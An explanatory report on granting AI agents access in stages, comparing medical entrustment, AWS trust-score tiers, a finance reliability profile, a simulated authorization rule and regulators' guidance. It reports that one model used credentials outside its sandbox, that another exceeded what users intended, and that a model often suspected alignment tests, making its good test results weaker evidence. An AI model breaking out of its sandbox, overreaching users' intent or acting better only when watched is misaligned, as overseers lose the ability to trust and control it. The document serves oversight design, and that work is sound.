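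Supervision also depends on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes a doctor deciding how closely to watch a student take a medical history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. It then discusses how that decision should change for a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. The student and the task are the same, but missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a cold.

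Some access cannot be earned quickly, however good the trainee is. In the emergency department studied in *Bridging the gap*, first-year doctors must be supervised at all times, so they may not be able to reach level 4 that year. The paper instead proposes three finer steps between levels 2 and 3.

Medicine has not settled how much evidence each step needs. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports no gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task. Supervisors also seem better at recognising very strong and very weak trainees than at sorting those in between. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, most students trusted to work unsupervised had skill ratings at or near the top, but so did 41% of the students whose written notes supervisors still wanted to check in full.

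Driving automation uses general levels instead. The standard scale, SAE J3016, classifies a car's system by how much of the driving it does and who takes over when it can't continue. Liu and colleagues trace such scales back to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. A single level works for a car because driving is one activity, and even then it applies only under stated conditions, such as motorways in good weather. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that agents can do far more than carry passengers. A level such as "works unsupervised" could therefore describe an agent that looks up orders or one that deletes customer records.

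### Amazon's graduated autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme from Amazon's cloud business that is closer to the driving levels. Each agent has one trust score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions:

Score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Safety covers staying within boundaries and using only permitted tools. Consistency is how closely the agent's tool use matches its past pattern. Compliance covers reasoning before acting and following guardrails, and efficiency means few retries and little waste. The score determines the agent's tier.

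| Tier | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Full access, audited afterwards |

An agent with 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 25 + 20 + 20 + 15 = 80, enough for the Trusted tier even with the five extra points that AWS requires for promotion. AWS therefore adds a minimum safety score. The company has to choose this minimum carefully, because an agent with 55 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 91, enough to keep full access if the minimum were lower than 55.

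Promotion requires a score above the threshold for the whole window of 50 actions. By the rule of three, 50 actions without a severe failure show only that the rate of such failures is below about 6%. An agent that fails severely once in 100 actions has about a 60% chance of completing 50 without a severe failure. For refund agent B, which sends $500,000 to the wrong account once in 10,000 refunds, the chance is 99.5%. At 10,000 refunds a month, the shop would process 50 in under four hours. A severe failure would drop out of the score just as quickly, although AWS keeps a longer history for each agent.

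The actions in the window may also differ from the ones the agent would be promoted to do. An agent on probation can only read, so the decision to let it write is based on a record with no writes. Medicine avoids this problem by having trainees do an activity under supervision before they do it alone. The Supervised tier works similarly for high-risk actions, so promotion from that tier is based on better evidence.

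The larger weakness is that a single score determines access to every tool, so an agent could gain permission to delete accounts by handling refunds well. A company using AWS's scheme can prevent this with a permanent rule against deletion, which no score can override.

Much of the scheme's protection doesn't depend on a long record. AWS enforces the tiers outside the agent's software, and demotes an agent immediately if its safety score falls below the floor or a filter detects a prompt injection. When one agent delegates to another, the action gets the lowest tier in the chain. Before each new version goes live, the company runs it through simulated attacks, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release.

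AWS also plants fake cases with known correct responses among the real work. These can include situations that are rare in ordinary traffic, so they're more informative than another 50 routine refunds. The rate at which operators reject the agent's proposals is a weaker signal. A 30% rejection rate caps the safety score at 70, but if operators reject only 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, the cap is 97 and has almost no effect.

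### A reliability profile that expires

In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu, a former acting head of one of the main US bank regulators, and colleagues propose an Agent Reliability Profile for finance. The profile has no overall score. In it, a company claims that one particular agent works reliably within four limits: how independently it acts, the setting it works in, the actions it may take and the controls around it. The claim covers the whole deployment, including the model, tools and credentials, so the same model needs a different profile in another department.

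Independence runs from T0 to T4, and each tier specifies what happens when the agent can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, and a person does the task | None needed |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with approval for every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at a known hazard | The person, after a handoff |
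| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | A tested safe state, with a person notified afterwards |

An agent with unspecified limits or an unspecified fallback gets no tier. Hsu and colleagues say the company must fix this gap or formally accept it as a high risk.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state can be safer than a lower-tier T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person. A refund agent that stops at a cap is an example of the T4 agent they describe.

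The profile also lists which of twelve classes of action the agent may and may not take. The classes run roughly from easiest to hardest to undo, starting with reading and ending with creating other agents. In one example, an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering may read records, analyse them, draft a report and recommend a decision. It may not close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or file a report with the authorities.

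This agent also has to meet minimum requirements: it must never attempt a prohibited filing or invent a fact in a report. Blocked attempts count, because otherwise an agent that tried to make a bad payment every day would have a clean record if the payment software blocked each one.

#### How approval logs change a tier

T2 depends on people reviewing the agent's work properly, so Hsu and colleagues would check whether they do. A company would look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It would also slip in harmless but wrong proposals, which software stops before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent is in practice at T3, even if its settings require approval.

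The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so by this standard they were running a T3 agent. Reclassifying the agent would not automatically restrict its access, but the company could not support its claim of T2. To claim T3 instead, the company would need evidence that the agent asks for help at the right moments and that the person can take over in time.

The planted errors are the most useful part of this test, because quick approvals and few rejections might just mean that the agent is good. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what catch rate or review time is needed for an approval to count as real.

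#### Expiry and shared faults

In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the profile lasts one month or until the model, tools or controls change materially. Adding a more consequential class of action normally voids it too. A good record is therefore never enough to widen access, because the company has to assess the new action first. This approach is stricter than AWS's scheme and closer to the medical one.

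Individual profiles can miss faults that many agents share. Some large banks let employees build agents on a common internal platform, and BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees do so. If the platform's template grants overly broad credentials, every agent built from it has the fault, but none of their profiles shows it.

The platform therefore gets its own profile, which states a limit on what any agent built there can do. A single agent that exceeds the limit disproves the claim and voids the profile of every agent on the platform. This is a sensible response to correlated failure, but it also creates a new common cause of failure because, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, an error in the platform's profile undermines every profile that relies on it.

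The profile is still a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues leave open which of its measurements best predict real incidents. Its tests include hidden instructions in outside material, but the profile doesn't certify that an agent's cybersecurity is adequate. A company would have to assess separately, and more fully, how easily the agent can be manipulated.

### Making access harder to gain than to lose

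AWS promotes agents slowly and demotes them immediately. This is cautious, and it also makes sense statistically. Suppose a shop doesn't know whether its agent fails severely once in 100 actions or once in 10,000. Fifty clean actions are only 1.6 times as likely from the better agent, so they are weak evidence that the shop has the better one. At least one severe failure in 50 actions is about 79 times as likely from the worse agent, so it is a good reason to withdraw access immediately.

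Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated such a rule. At each interval, a formula combines three signals between 0 and 1:

Readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each readiness score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. To move up one level, an agent needs three scores in a row at least 0.05 above the next level's threshold. The agent moves down immediately if its score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval.

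Shihab and colleagues generated 100 artificial histories of 100 intervals each. In every history, the agent got worse at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared this asymmetric rule with four others: a fixed level, a symmetric rule that needed three readings in a row to raise or lower the level, and two versions of the asymmetric rule, one using only trust and the other only risk.

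When the agent suddenly got worse, the asymmetric rule cut its authority in the same interval, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. The asymmetric rule also began restoring authority sooner, after 10.7 intervals of recovery compared with 17.1, even though it is meant to make authority hard to regain. This is probably because both rules have the same conditions for raising authority, but the asymmetric rule sometimes cuts it further, which makes the first step back easier to reach. The simulation measured only the time to that first step, not the time to regain full authority.

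Deciding by risk alone worked badly. That version made 24% of its increases in access while the agent was still in its bad period, because the risk signal fluctuated from one interval to the next.

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over several intervals. The table gives the average number of intervals, out of the 20 in the bad period, in which the agent had more authority than its readiness justified.

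| Speed of decline | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When readiness declined gradually, the asymmetric rule did about as badly as never changing the agent's authority. The rule could lower the agent's level only if readiness fell by more than 0.10 in one interval, which rarely happened even though readiness fell by about 0.31 in total, or roughly two levels.

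A second trigger could fix this by lowering the level whenever readiness is too low for it. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. AWS's scheme already has one, since an agent loses its tier when its score reaches the bottom of the range. But a score averaged over 50 actions reacts slowly. If it's a simple average, an agent with 90 points whose actions suddenly start scoring 40 stays in the Trusted tier for another 19 actions. A company needs both triggers, plus caps that limit the loss before either one takes effect.

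The simulation also varied the rule's settings. When the required margin was raised from 0.03 to 0.07, the first step back came after 12.6 intervals instead of 9.2. Requiring four readings in a row instead of two delayed it from 9.5 to 11.7 intervals. Changing the trigger for a cut from a drop of 0.05 to one of 0.15 had no effect on recovery. Changing the weights produced delays of between 10.0 and 12.6 intervals, with no clear pattern.

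Agents in the same condition can also have different authority. In one constructed case, two agents ended with identical trust, stability and risk, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3 because of their different histories. A manager who saw only the levels would misjudge how the agents were doing.

The signals are synthetic, no AI agent was involved, and the levels don't correspond to actual permissions, so the numbers can't predict how a real deployment would behave. The failure under gradual decline is more general because it follows from the rule.

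### Whether a good record earns access

Staged schemes are based on the assumption that an agent with a good record should get wider access. The assumption is reasonable for frequent failures, because an agent that gets a fifth of its refunds wrong has almost no chance of handling 50 correctly in a row. A live record is also based on real customers instead of simulated ones.

If the shop tolerates at most $1 per refund in expected losses from rare, severe errors it hasn't seen, *n* clean refunds justify a cap of about *n*/3 dollars. Fifty clean refunds would allow a cap of $17, and a full month of 10,000 would allow about $3,300. Even these caps assume that large refunds go wrong no more often than small ones, so the shop should collect the evidence on refunds of the size it wants to allow.

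That can take a long time. The shop's refunds between $500 and $2,000 need staff approval, and 6,000 clean trials would be enough to justify removing it. If the shop gets 20 such requests a month, collecting those trials from live requests would take 25 years. Realistic simulation could be faster, but for 20 refunds a month, the shop might as well keep the approval.

#### Updates

A model update can make a long record irrelevant. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Although the update was a large improvement, a company relying on its long record of the old model would have had the wrong estimate for the new one. Other updates make behavior worse,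 as when OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed what users intended.

An agent's access should therefore expire by default when its model changes, as in Hsu and colleagues' profile. AWS tests each new version before release, but its description doesn't include a rule for resetting the agent's tier. A company using AWS's scheme should add one, at least for actions it can't undo.

Expiry also limits how much trust a record can justify. If the shop changes models every two months, no version handles more than 20,000 refunds, and even a record with no severe failures would only put their rate below about 1 in 6,700. The shop could keep an old version for longer, but it might then miss an improvement as large as the one in Mythos.

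#### Agents that suspect a test

A test result is also weaker evidence if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic says such suspicions make the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better behaviour in tests rather than in general.

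Live records are less exposed to this problem because the work is real, but an agent might still act differently once more is at stake or nobody has to approve its actions. AWS's planted cases could help if the agent can't tell them from real ones. The company should also compare the agent's behaviour just before and just after each promotion. Neither check is as dependable as a cap, which works whether or not the agent suspects a test.

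According to Fintech News Singapore, IMDA warns that users may over-trust systems that have performed reliably in the past. If staff review an agent's work less carefully after each good month, they will miss more of its errors, and its record will keep looking better even if the errors don't become rarer.

### What regulators ask

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, gives US banks no rules for AI agents. Three federal agencies issued it jointly in April to replace guidance from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice from another of the three, explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it does cover.

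Agents are not exempt from supervision, though. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still apply their general risk management to them. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

A later federal framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) comes closer to linking an agent's authority to its failures. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows. A simple program that can start payments may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This is the right way to think about severity, but the framework only suggests stricter controls and doesn't require banks to set a separate limit on how much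 AI risk they will accept.

Under Singapore's framework, an agent's risk depends partly on the range of its actions, whether they can be reversed and how independently it works. IMDA recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. It also recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them afterwards. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

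IMDA lists five kinds of harmful outcome: wrong actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It also warns that one agent's mistake can spread to other agents. A company could use these categories to decide what to test, but the limits an agent needs can also depend on the cause of the harm. For example, separating private data from untrusted text helps prevent a data breach by an attacker, while a list of approved recipients helps prevent one caused by a mistyped address.

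Hsu and colleagues describe a model published by Singapore's central bank in July 2026, in which software checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. They also note that the EU's binding AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk and requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but doesn't define a scale of autonomy.

None of the US or Singaporean guidance is a binding rule that sets an agent's authority by how it fails. A bank could follow the OCC's suggestion and restrict an agent because its errors would be expensive, but it would have to write its own rule to restrict one because its copies fail together or because a customer can persuade it to make a payment.
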